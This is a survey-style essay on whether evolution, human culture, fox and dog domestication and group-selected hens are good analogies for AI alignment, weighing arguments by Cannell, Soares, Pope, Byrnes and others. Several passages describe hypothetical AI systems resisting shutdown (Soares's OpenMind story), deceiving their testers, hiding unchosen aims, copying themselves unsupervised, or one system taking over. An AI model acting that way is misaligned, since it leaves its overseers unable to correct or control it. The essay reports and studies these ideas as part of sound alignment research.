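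A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that if evolutionary success is measured by a species' total body mass, cattle come first. Cattle are abundant because people eat them. We can't infer what cattle want from their numbers, so it is risky to infer from human numbers that human desires match fitness. As with the rival analyses of inflammation in mice, people can agree on all the data and still reach opposite conclusions because they count different things.

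The measure in the table's last row comes from *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026. It distinguishes between a gene as a unit of heredity, which Gregor Mendel studied in peas, and a gene as a stretch of the DNA molecule. If selection favoured making more of the molecule, animals should fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA, which would take almost no resources. They don't do this, and human red blood cells even lose their DNA as they mature. A spare copy inside a cell gives an animal no extra descendants. Selection spreads the trait, and DNA is the material that happens to carry it.

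This weakens the pessimists' example of parents who let doctors replace all the DNA in their child's cells. If the replacement carried the same heritable traits and passed them on, the parents would have lost nothing that selection favours.

The essay then argues that humans are partly aligned after all, because most people want a future full of people like themselves. This step is weaker, because selection acts on differences, and a future full of people who love music and walk on two legs doesn't require any particular person to have children. Someone who cared about fitness would want their own variants to replace other people's. TekhneMakre reports being revolted by the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of TekhneMakre, and many people would probably feel the same.

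Steven Byrnes pointed out in the comments on Cannell's essay that the history of evolution so far fits several criteria equally well. The criterion could be the number of copies in DNA, or it could also count accurate computer simulations of DNA, or any molecule that does the same job. These criteria have always agreed, like the red doors and red objects in the maze. If people replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule or moved their minds into computers, the outcome could be a total failure by one criterion and a complete success by another.

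Byrnes later made the same point with a story in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). A minor goddess called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago, with drives that lead to high fitness in Africa at that time, and returns today to see how they are doing. We can't tell whether she would be pleased, because many different aims would have led her to the same design. AI developers, by contrast, can say what they intended. Anyone who uses human history to predict whether they will succeed has to explain why one measure of fitness resembles their intentions more than other measures do.

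### Drives that persist

Kaj Sotala, also writing in 2023, reached an optimistic conclusion by a different argument. Cannell argues that evolution succeeded in optimising humans for fitness, whereas Sotala denies that fitness was the target and treats it as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait.

His example is a breeder who wants light-coloured moths. Of 100 moths, 36 are light, 48 are intermediate and 16 are dark, and one gene with a light and a dark version determines the colour. The breeder mates all the light moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each of these moths contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, the light version rises from 60% to 67.5% of all copies. Each copy of the light version has left 45 copies on average, and each copy of the dark version 32.5. These averages are the fitnesses of the two versions,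 and they measure how strongly the breeder favoured light moths. But it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness.

The calculation is the same when birds select moths by eating the ones they can see. Sotala therefore describes human evolution as selection for a long list of traits, such as wanting sex, wanting children, caring for children and enjoying stories. People still have all of these traits.

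He also disputes that contraception broke a link that had held until recently. People have limited their families for a very long time, often by killing newborns or leaving them to die. Anthropologists who studied the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry their young children and tend to want few of them, while farmers can put children to work and tend to want more. On this account, people have always weighed children against other things. In a 2022 survey, 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, so a large majority either had children or wanted them.

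Sotala concludes that selected drives persist even when abilities grow enormously. If developers consistently train an AI toward one goal, it might keep that goal even more reliably than humans have kept their concern for children, which competes with many other drives. He regards this as weak evidence and warns against relying on analogies.

One critic replied that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already been through a dangerous and draining pregnancy. Another questioned the moth example. A breeder can choose to prefer any colour, and that choice then determines fitness, but with birds the favoured colour depends on the surroundings. Dark moths spread in sooty industrial cities and light moths spread where the air was clean, in both cases because they survived. "Selection for surviving and reproducing" explains both changes, whereas "selection for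 dark colour" explains only the first. Fitness is therefore more than a measure in nature, even if no animal needs to aim at it.

The larger problem is that pessimists also think drives persist. They argue that people kept the same drives while the consequences of those drives changed. In reply to critics, Sotala accepted this argument and said he objected only to a stronger version, in which a trained system's behaviour is bound to become unrecognisable.

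This leaves open whether new behaviour from old drives would please whoever instilled them. One critic cited the eradication of smallpox as a case where old drives, such as the fear of death, led people to do something no earlier human had done. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the motive and celebrated the result. Byrnes gives less reassuring examples. Ev gave people a drive to explore so that they would learn their surroundings, and many now satisfy it by exploring imaginary worlds in video games. She also gave them hunger, and some now take drugs to suppress it.

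In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight distinguishes how well evolution broke fitness down into simpler goals from how well it aligned people with those goals, but admits that this way of talking may be "pure gibberish". Sotala's evidence mostly concerns how well people have kept the simpler goals, so it is encouraging for developers who can train directly for what they want. Developers who train for a stand-in, such as high user ratings, also have to worry about whether they chose the stand-in well, and the human record on that is less encouraging.

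### Births and descendants

How we interpret population growth also depends on its cause. The world's population more than tripled between the 1950s and 2024 because far fewer children died, even though parents were choosing to have fewer of them. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women were having about 2.3 children each on average, down from about five in the 1950s.

More than half of all countries were already below 2.1 births per woman, roughly the level that keeps a population steady when few children die. The UN expected the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that even most tyrants, who had the power to produce thousands of children, never tried.

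Having fewer children could still increase fitness in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each than parents with six, and if those two became richer and healthier, their parents might end up with more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Low fertility would then be an adaptive strategy rather than a mismatch.

Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this idea in a 2012 paper, *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*. They followed about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants, over four generations. People who had few children had descendants who were more successful socially and economically, and this benefit was greatest in families that were already well off. But people with few children did not end up with more descendants. The number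 of children a person had strongly predicted how many descendants followed.

The study can't rule out a fitness benefit that takes many more generations to appear, or one that would matter only in a famine or a war. It covers a single country, and the researchers couldn't assign family sizes at random. Still, it is good evidence against the claim that modern parents are indirectly maximising fitness. Their choices seem to favour their children's status and comfort, even though this somewhat reduces the number of their descendants. This fits the pessimists' account of individuals but doesn't contradict Cannell's claim about the species.

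Cannell responds to falling birth rates by arguing that only the past counts as evidence. Pessimists can't use a prediction that AI will end humanity to show that evolution failed, and then use that failure to predict that AI will end humanity. He is right that this would be circular. But the fall in births and the choices behind it are already in the past, so they count as evidence. TekhneMakre points out that what people say they want is also evidence we have now, including some people's stated wish to leave biology behind altogether.

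Other commenters expect selection to correct the decline. People who don't want children leave few descendants, so later generations will come mostly from those who do. This is plausible over many generations if the desire for children is heritable and conditions stay fairly stable. Critics reply that technology changes conditions much faster than that. The modern contraceptive pill has been available for less than seventy years, about three generations, so it is too early to tell whether selection will correct the decline.

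### Would the same success satisfy AI developers?

TekhneMakre explains why humans are so numerous without appealing to alignment. People invent technology for their own reasons, technology makes them powerful, and powerful organisms tend to become numerous. Almost any goal would have led people to secure food and fight disease, because it is hard to achieve anything while starving. To learn what people want, we should look at what they do when they no longer worry about survival, and in rich countries they have fewer children.

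This explanation points to a causal difference between the two cases. Human genes are inside human bodies, so when people use their power to stay alive, their genes survive too, whatever those people intended. An AI system's survival doesn't secure human welfare in this way. A system that secured its own power supply and made many copies of itself would be copying its own parameters, and people would benefit only if it also cared about them or needed them.

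Readers raised a related objection to *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, a 2024 essay in which Katja Grace defends a view close to Cannell's. One replied that her argument supports predicting that AI will eventually be very good at surviving, not that it will do roughly what its makers tried to train it to do. Developers want honest and useful systems, not merely ones that survive.

Cannell answers that he was comparing the evolution of genes with the evolution of technology, not a human with a single AI. Engineers copy the designs that work and drop those that don't, so designs that serve people should spread, as genes that served their own replication did. This restores some of the missing link between power and the criterion. But it works only while people control the copying and can tell a design that serves them from one that merely appears to. Genetic evolution required no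 such judgment, because genes that weren't copied disappeared.

### The missing ruins

The best feature of Cannell's argument is that he named an observation that would have counted against it. If intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we should find the remains of species that did so. How strongly their absence supports him depends on how many species ever became intelligent enough to do so.

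One commenter listed three possible explanations for why we know of no earlier intelligent species that stopped reproducing. Intelligent species may rarely stop reproducing, intelligence may be so rare that there were no earlier cases, or intelligent species may usually leave biology behind so quickly that each planet gets only one. As far as anyone knows, humans are the only species on Earth to have built cities, so the record contains one unfinished trial and no failures so far. We would expect such a record even if the risk of failure were high. Also, if our own ancestors had failed, nobody would be here to record it.

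An ancient failure would be hard to recognise. In 2018, Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank examined whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation from millions of years ago. They concluded that buildings and machines would be unlikely to survive and that the best evidence would be chemical traces in sediment. We can learn little about motives even from well-preserved remains. Neanderthals made tools and died out about 40,000 years ago, but we can't tell from their bones how many children they wanted.

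### Where the two sides differ

In the same comment thread, Byrnes tried to separate the points in dispute by setting out four claims about a system trained on some criterion X.

1. The system will not necessarily want X itself.
2. The system cannot possibly want X itself.
3. If nobody makes a special effort to align the system, the probability that it will fail catastrophically and achieve no X at all is some number, which Byrnes left blank.
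4. If the system ends up wanting Y, which is closely related to X, it will still bring about a lot of X.

Byrnes thought that everyone accepted the first claim and rejected the second. Cannell mostly agreed, but objected that many people do want fitness in any sense that matters. In his view, a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted fitness as explicitly as anyone could before biologists defined it. They disagree largely about what "explicitly" means.

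The blank matters much more. Byrnes guessed that Soares would fill it in with about 90%. Byrnes himself suggested about 50% for the kind of AI he expected people to build, which differs from today's language models. He refused to give a figure for learning systems in general, because the number depends on the training method. He agreed with Cannell that humans have so far done much better than scoring zero on fitness, but thought evolution too unlike AI training for this to help fill in the blank.

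Cannell's case depends most on the claim about Y, since it requires human drives to have been close enough to fitness. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares had already considered the idea that people's care for children is "pretty close". Byrnes answered that the closeness may not last. He appealed to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone pursues the measure itself. The more a system can reshape the world, he argued, the more ways it will find to get Y without X. He would want to know what X and Y were before predicting anything. Cannell replied that whether this happens depends on many details, and that it hasn't happened to humans so far.

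Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as failure. Another commenter guessed that the future would contain about 1% of the human genes it could contain if people cared only about spreading them, and called this a failure. Cannell said that he wouldn't normally call 1% of the maximum a failure, since nobody describes a person with $100 billion as bad at getting rich because the world holds a thousand times more wealth. He added that the pessimists he was answering predict extinction, not a future that falls short of the best one. That is a fair reply to them, but it also means that his argument, if it works, shows developers only that the result will be better than nothing.

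Humanity did well by the standard of fitness although many individuals care little about it, because their differences average out over a large population. Cannell expects the same of AI if many systems share power, but he says the comparison would no longer hold if a single system took over. That would be like one person from the Middle Ages gaining magical control of the world. He puts the chance that such a world would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50% and 90%, and describes the corresponding risk from AI as high.

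## Human culture: the argument that abilities will outrun alignment

The title of Cannell's essay ends with the question "what sharp left turn?" Soares had used "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) to mean a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly become general, but its good behaviour does not carry over to the new situations those abilities create.

Human history is Soares's main example. People reached the moon although natural selection never selected for skill at rocket engineering. The mental abilities that had helped our ancestors survive also worked for rocketry. Soares notes that human machines far outperform any animal on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He expects some AI system to master physics, bioengineering and psychology in a similar way, without specific training in its most impressive skills.

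Human drives did not change to match the abilities that came with culture. People can now work out that eating helps them leave descendants, but they still eat because they are hungry. They also invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

Soares's argument doesn't require that an AI first learn to redesign itself, though he thinks that could happen. Humans outstripped chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

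He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its systems in video games and finds them easy to direct. They let certain characters switch them off, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities grow rapidly. Training that made it think more accurately, such as by correcting its assumption that bad outcomes are unlikely, still works, but training that made it accept being switched off stops working, because a system can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running.

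Soares expects this difference because false beliefs and poor plans lead to failure at nearly every task, so many kinds of training push a system towards the same general skills. He sees no comparable pressure towards the goals its makers prefer.

A commenter asked why a system should learn to resist shutdown at about the same time as it learns to do science, even if both skills have the same underlying logical structure. Matter and energy are fundamentally the same, so someone before the industrial revolution could have argued that people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter. But a single gram of matter takes about as much energy as a large power station generates in a day, so even vast amounts of energy yield very little matter. Similarly, an AI might become an excellent scientist long before it pursues goals consistently enough to resist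 its makers.

### A lifetime of learning, lost at death

Soares expected some readers to reply that culture alone explains the human leap, and he chose not to argue the point. Pope (2023) developed that reply in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

In most species, what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Selection slightly changes the species' genes, and the next generation starts learning from scratch. Humans broke this pattern by passing on some of their knowledge through culture.

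Pope estimates how much learning had been lost. He takes a generation to be 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes roughly 1.2 billion in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns entered its culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

These inputs are guesses, and nobody knows how to compare an update in one brain with a genetic change in a whole population. But the gap is so large that the conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off. If it is a hundred times too high, culture is still a thousand times as fast as genetic evolution.

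On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, but the improvement made little difference until people could build on what earlier generations had learned. Predictions of how suddenly an AI system will improve as its developers enlarge it should therefore be based on the smooth improvement in brains, not on the leap in civilisation.

AI developers also divide their computing power differently than evolution did. Evolution, the outer loop, took one small step per generation, while learning within each lifetime, the inner loop, took billions of steps whose results were then lost. Developers put most of their computing into one large training run and keep the result. OpenAI tuned its methods for the language model GPT-4 on much smaller models, and could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. Pope doubts that all this tuning used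 as much computing as the final run.

Developers usually train each new model from scratch, so they lose the computing that went into older ones. But each leading model takes far more computing to train than the one before. If each took ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing the computing from all the earlier models would add only about 11% to the latest model's total, too little to produce a leap in abilities like the one that came with human culture.

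Researchers have also tried building a large inner loop on purpose. In one method for training networks to pick up new tasks quickly, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance.

### The exploding cars

Pope draws from this the general rule that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and AI development lacks that mechanism, then evolution gives us no reason to predict a similar leap in AI. He thinks people shouldn't even use evolution as an illustration.

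He explains the rule with a story about carmakers. None of their prototypes has exploded, but someone warns that more powerful cars will, because cars from a company called EVO-Inc. sometimes did. The carmakers investigate and find that "insane space clowns" ran EVO-Inc. and used landmines as hubcaps. The carmakers can avoid that problem by not using landmines. If they copied safety lessons from EVO-Inc.'s crashes, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

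Toxicologists reason the same way. Once they knew what protects mice from aflatoxin, they stopped treating healthy mice as evidence that the poison is safe for humans.

Pope says AI would repeat the human leap for the same reasons only if developers built an inner loop whose training signal leaves out what they want, gave it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer loop, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks this would be a bad idea even for someone who cared only about making AI more capable.

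Pope still thinks very fast progress is possible in other ways: AI systems could speed up AI research, which they now partly do, or they could seek out their own training data. He prefers to discuss these routes directly because developers can run experiments on them. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capability, and predicted that no advance would ruin any of the techniques. He suggested testing this by picking random pairs and measuring how much the advance interferes with the technique. He is more worried about systems that choose their own data, because models get their values mostly from data and repeated rounds could change those values in unexpected ways.

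One critic replied that Soares's argument never needed an extreme jump, because a modest gain around the human level might let a system understand how its developers test it and deceive them. This is a fair reading of Soares, who was describing intelligence general enough to be dangerous. On this reading, the argument no longer relies on a sharp break in human history, so researchers would have to establish the danger by studying such systems.

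### What the rule would exclude

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Pope's rule would invalidate most arguments from past cases, because we can often explain an earlier outcome by a mechanism that doesn't directly apply to the new situation. He also asked readers to imagine a different history, in which human abilities grew steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their fitness. He argued that this history would have made us less worried about AI, so our real history should make us more worried.

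Pope answered that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other, such as the dust on a pillow and North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. He also thought the imagined history was nearly impossible. He said evolution and AI development share some causes, but those causes play different roles. More optimisation leads to more progress in both, which implies continued progress in AI as developers use more computing, but a leap in evolution once culture makes a huge reserve of learning usable.

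Pope also put the disagreement in terms of probabilities. If the human leap was likely given a general tendency among learning systems to make such leaps, and unlikely without one, it is strong evidence for that tendency. Pope thinks the leap was almost certain either way, because the culture bottleneck was enough to produce it. If so, the leap is not evidence for or against the tendency.

Mowshowitz accepted that if the outcome was inevitable, people should discuss its causes instead of citing the outcome, but he added that most people didn't find those causes obvious until they saw the result. That is a good reason to study the human case, but not a reason to count it as further evidence once we know the causes. The rule is also narrower than he feared, because it rules out only inferences that depend on the missing mechanism.

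He also objected that the clowns in the car story stand for natural selection, which tells us little about human carelessness. If people instead ran a leading company that used landmines as hubcaps, we should trust other companies less to notice obvious dangers.

### How well do we understand culture?

Pope's rule applies only if his explanation of the human leap is correct. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thinks this explanation is between speculative and wrong, because many animals pass on useful information without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers transfer microbes and hormones to their offspring, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys could copy far more than they do. If animals could have made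 enormous progress just by passing on more knowledge, he would expect them to have evolved to do so long before humans.

Pope replied that these channels were already nearly full. In his view, a young chimpanzee that learns from its mother to crack nuts gets a head start, but its mother had the same one, so knowledge doesn't build up over generations. Kulveit answered that capacity was probably not the limit, because learning more also has drawbacks and other improvements may have helped the animal more.

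He proposes instead that culture began a second evolutionary process, in which ideas compete and spread through many brains at once, and that this process led to discoveries such as fire, symbolic language and trade. He illustrates the difference with a fantasy world where anyone who repeats exactly the right 128 bits casts a spell and becomes 50% fitter. For millions of years, animals there might have had room for 128 bits without ever finding the right ones. A leap in that world would come from stumbling on a piece of code, and something similar could happen in AI even though training uses computing efficiently.

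A critic of Kulveit said that without symbolic language, animals can't pass on much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit took this as support for his own view, because language is more like new software than extra data, and new software can arrive suddenly.

Our species appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. This delay is consistent with Pope's account, because knowledge that builds on itself can grow very slowly at first. But we would also expect a long delay if people had to stumble on the right inventions, so the dates don't show which explanation is right.

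Pope pointed out that culture need not have been the only cause of the leap in human abilities. If the leap required several causes, and one was that a vast amount of learning had been going to waste, then a process without that waste won't repeat the leap. This answers critics who only propose additional causes, but not Kulveit, who doubts that the wasted learning was the important cause.

Doubt about the explanation restores some of the evidence that Pope's rule removes. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the culture bottleneck would have produced the human leap by itself, and thinks that otherwise only a general tendency could have produced it. The leap had a probability of 1 if there is such a tendency and 0.8 if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so the leap is very weak evidence for the tendency. Someone who is only 50% sure gets a ratio of 2, still modest. A rough explanation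 can remove most of the support for an extrapolation, but removing all of it requires near certainty that the explanation is correct and complete.

### Judging ideas and keeping them

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to offer detailed lessons. But he argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that Pope explains only part of human progress. Pope covers how people produce and share ideas, but people also have to pick out the good ones and keep building on them.

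Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could also improve without outside data, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Software that checks formal proofs can provide similar feedback in mathematics. Humans developed most of mathematics without such software because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, and they get better at this with practice. They use the same ability in law and military strategy, where no program can supply the right answer.

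Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that the publicly available models of the time lacked this full combination to any significant degree. He argued that their judgments didn't accumulate, though he didn't deny that they could judge ideas. A person who sees that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and new textbooks leave out old mistakes. A model could correct itself within a conversation, but its parameters stayed the same afterwards unless its developers trained it again.

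Byrnes therefore thought the counterpart of the human leap was still to come. Over the past 100,000 years, humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains and without anyone giving them better training. The language models he had in mind improved because people supplied more data, more computing power and better methods. A system that could improve without this help might change much faster, though he expected the transition to take longer than a single training run.

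Such a system would also change the conditions it operates in, as Shah and colleagues' agent did on a small scale by destroying all the monsters. Experiments would keep correcting its beliefs under the new conditions, but no experiment shows whether an outcome is good. This is how Byrnes reconstructs Soares's claim that abilities carry over to new conditions better than goals do.

The researcher Beren Millidge has argued the opposite, that goals carry over to new situations better than abilities do. People generally find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly virus can still be firmly against making one. If training can give an AI preferences like these, they could guide it in situations where its abilities far exceed those of its makers.

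Byrnes doubts that such preferences would survive repeated changes in what the system knows and can do, but he thinks much depends on supervision. In his story, the goddess Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems and intervene. Another comment on Soares's essay calls for examining differences like this one, because any solution to alignment will exploit at least one way in which AI is unlike evolution. Citing humans alone therefore can't show which plans would work.

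### Inner loops in AI

Pope's conclusion also depends on AI having no large inner loop whose learning is lost. One reader suggested that newer models have such a loop, because they solve hard problems by writing out very long chains of reasoning and so do a lot of work between parameter updates. The reader thought this came close to meeting Pope's three conditions.

Another reader, persuaded by Pope's essay, saw two differences. Training can adjust a model according to what its reasoning contained, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. A model's parameters also already hold a great deal about human values, so it doesn't start each chain of reasoning from nothing. These are good replies about training, but they apply less well to a model in use, which may work something out and then lose it when the session ends.

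Kulveit pointed to this loss in 2023. If someone explained a new fact to GPT-4 and then opened a new chat window, the fact was lost, while a person would have remembered it. He concluded that AI systems obviously learn less efficiently than is possible. A system keeps some of what it has learned if it saves notes or if its developers train it on its past work. So AI may have a reserve like the one Pope describes in evolution, but that doesn't show the reserve is nearly as large.

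Another critic suggested looking at the whole industry, where companies copy the methods that do best on benchmarks. This competition acts as a weak outer loop around many enormous training runs, and some companies may not supervise their runs carefully. Pope answered that the human leap involved a 100,000-fold to billion-fold increase in usable optimisation, and that he didn't expect any developer to gain so much over its rivals. The critic replied that a better learning algorithm could produce new abilities without such a jump in computing. Pope agreed that sudden gains of this kind were more likely, but said they would have different causes from the human leap. Developers can look for such gains by letting a system keep what it learns during use and measuring how much faster it improves.

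## Dogs and children: two rival biological cases

Contraception, population growth and culture are all part of the history of humans under natural selection. Other biological processes also shape what a creature wants. Two examples are selective breeding, in which a person decides which animals reproduce, and upbringing, in which a child's brain learns from its own experiences. People have proposed each as a better guide to AI than natural selection, and the two lead to different conclusions.

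### Breeding for good behaviour

In January 2026, a critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that training a language model resembles breeding dogs. Breeders choose which traits to favour and what surroundings the animals live in, much as AI developers choose the texts, tasks and rewards. People selected dogs for behaving well around them, not for spreading their genes by every possible means, so the critic judges dogs by how they treat people. Dogs do well on this test. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

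Unlike human evolution, breeding involves a person with an intention. We can therefore ask whether the traits breeders favoured captured what they wanted, and whether the animals' motives match those traits.

The critic also thinks gradient descent should work better than breeding, because it doesn't have to wait for a useful variation to turn up. A language model also has a concept of what people want from a companion, which a dog's genome lacks.

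However, no dog has ever had much power over its owner. The critic admits that a superintelligence with a dog's mind might replace humanity with artificial owners who played with it more and cared for it better. In an ordinary home, a dog that loves people would behave the same as one that loves whatever best fills the role of owner, just as an agent that seeks doors behaves the same as one that seeks red things when every door is red.

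### Domestication and blind selection

*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, applies the idea of domestication to the whole AI industry. It responds to the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection and so favour selfish ones. AI systems vary, people copy some more than others, and the copies keep many of the originals' features, so Lewontin's conditions hold.

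Boudry and Friederich reply that the same conditions hold for dogs, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. They think the important question is whether selection is blind. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems still qualify, because people decide which ones to train and release, even though AI now does part of the work of building them. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself and letting them compete.

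A domesticated AI system isn't necessarily safe. An army could have complete control over the reproduction of its AI weapons and use it to keep improving whichever were the most lethal. AI systems could also "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

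Markets can also produce results that no company intended, but Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition, because customers and regulators demanded safety. They admit that AI is a harder case, because a reactor has a few well-understood ways to fail, while a general AI system could fail in many ways and its makers don't understand well how it works. But breeders also worked for centuries without knowing about DNA. They sometimes got unpleasant surprises, such as potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated, but they still chose what to select for.

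A more difficult objection is that a selfish AI might work out what its makers select for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a good reply to Hendrycks, who claims that selection creates selfishness, but it doesn't help with inner alignment. Ordinary training might give a system an aim its makers didn't choose, and the system would then have a reason to hide that aim even if nothing had ever selected for selfishness. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave out the related argument that survival is useful for almost any goal.

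They also quote Darwin on a limit of breeding: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." A breeder who wants friendly animals has to choose the ones that act friendly.

### The tame foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. His colleague Lyudmila Trut later took over the experiment and described its methods in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Experimenters offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test monthly until the pup was six or seven months old. By the 1990s, they let only about 5% of males and 20% of females breed. They didn't train the foxes and kept contact with people brief, so that any change in temperament would come from the genes.

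In the sixth generation, some pups began to whimper for attention and lick the experimenters as dogs do. These "elite" foxes made up 2% of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that the share rose to 18% in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70 to 80% by 1999.

The same institute has bred foxes for aggression since 1970. The breeders choose foxes by how far away a person is when the fox turns hostile and by how fiercely it reacts (Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues, 2015, *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*). After more than 40 generations, these foxes avoid people and are difficult to handle. Experiments have shown that the difference between the two lines is genetic, so the breeders' choice of criterion determined which temperament they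 got.

Selection seems to have worked partly by changing how the foxes learn. Ordinary pups start to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks, but tame pups don't until nine weeks or later, which gives them more time to form bonds with people. This fits Pope's view that the genome shapes a learner and influences its values only indirectly.

The friendliness also has limits. When several tame pups meet a handler, they snarl fiercely at each other as they compete for attention. The experimenters selected foxes for how they treat people, which did not necessarily make them gentle in general.

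### What the foxes started with

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the 1880s. Popular accounts often leave out this history and say that he turned wild foxes into pets within ten generations. The Canadian foxes were unusually friendly, and Belyaev favoured exceptionally calm animals when he chose his founders. Trut had also written that the founders were tamer than wild foxes. Most of the rapid change therefore came from making existing tendencies more common. When Belyaev's group tried the same experiment with wild river otters, few bred in captivity, and the group gave up.

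Developers who train a language model to be helpful are in a similar position to Belyaev. The model can already produce many kinds of behaviour it learned from human text, and the developers can make some of them more common. The foxes are evidence that selection can do this quickly if the wanted behaviour is already present, but much weaker evidence that it can create a good temperament from nothing.

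Most of the dispute about the foxes concerns their bodies. Belyaev thought that selecting only for tameness had also produced floppy ears, curled tails and patchy coats, changes that biologists call the domestication syndrome. If he was right, selecting for one trait can produce others that nobody wanted, and the same could happen in AI training.

Lord and colleagues found little evidence for this. Patchy coats had already appeared on the Canadian farms. Ears stayed floppy for longer than usual in 0.23% of the selected foxes and 0.17% of the unselected ones. Tails curled in 9% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, but both populations descended from so few animals that chance could explain even large genetic differences. A small study, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, also found that the skulls of selected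 and unselected farm foxes differed less from each other than either did from those of wild foxes.

Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, replied that these critics had defined the syndrome too narrowly. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, report Zeder's further reply that finding signs of the syndrome in the founders can't show that there is no syndrome. Gleeson and Wilson accept that domesticated animals share some changes but attribute them mainly to disrupted reproduction, such as less competition between males for mates. On this account, the physical changes need not be side effects of tameness.

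Neither side denies that the foxes became tamer. But Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, point out that all domesticated animals are tame because tameness is part of what "domesticated" means. A list of domesticated species leaves out failures such as the otters, so it can't show how often attempts to tame animals succeed. Citing dogs as evidence that people usually get what they select for has the same problem.

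### Hens judged by the cage

Breeders also have to decide whether to judge animals individually or in groups. Hens caged together may peck each other to death, so farmers often trim their beaks. Breeding from the best individual layers can make the pecking worse by favouring aggressive hens, as in Davis's dialogue.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, in which Muir housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. The annual death rate fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement coming by the third. Unselected hens that lived alone, with no neighbours to attack them, had a death rate of 9.1%.

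The number of eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year, counting the hens that died. This was mainly because more hens stayed alive. The average hen survived 169 days of the year in the second generation and 348 in the sixth, while the laying rate rose from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 days. We can estimate how much each change contributed:

- with only the higher laying rate: 169 × 0.68 ≈ 115 eggs
- with only the better survival: 348 × 0.52 ≈ 181 eggs

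Muir compared these hens with an unselected line and did not breed a parallel line from the best individual layers. The figures therefore show that judging whole cages can greatly reduce deaths, but we can't tell from them how many deaths the individual method would have caused or what the hens' motives were.

The experiment is more useful as evidence about outer alignment. Muir bred productive hens that could live together by selecting them in a way that took into account the harm they did to each other. Developers who train several AI agents to work together face a similar choice between rewarding each agent for its own output and rewarding it for the team's.

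### Learning from reward

Foxes and hens changed because people selected their genes. Pope and the alignment researcher Alex Turner prefer to compare AI training with the way values form during a person's life. Rewards change a child's brain directly, as in the ice cream example, just as reinforcement learning changes a network's parameters.

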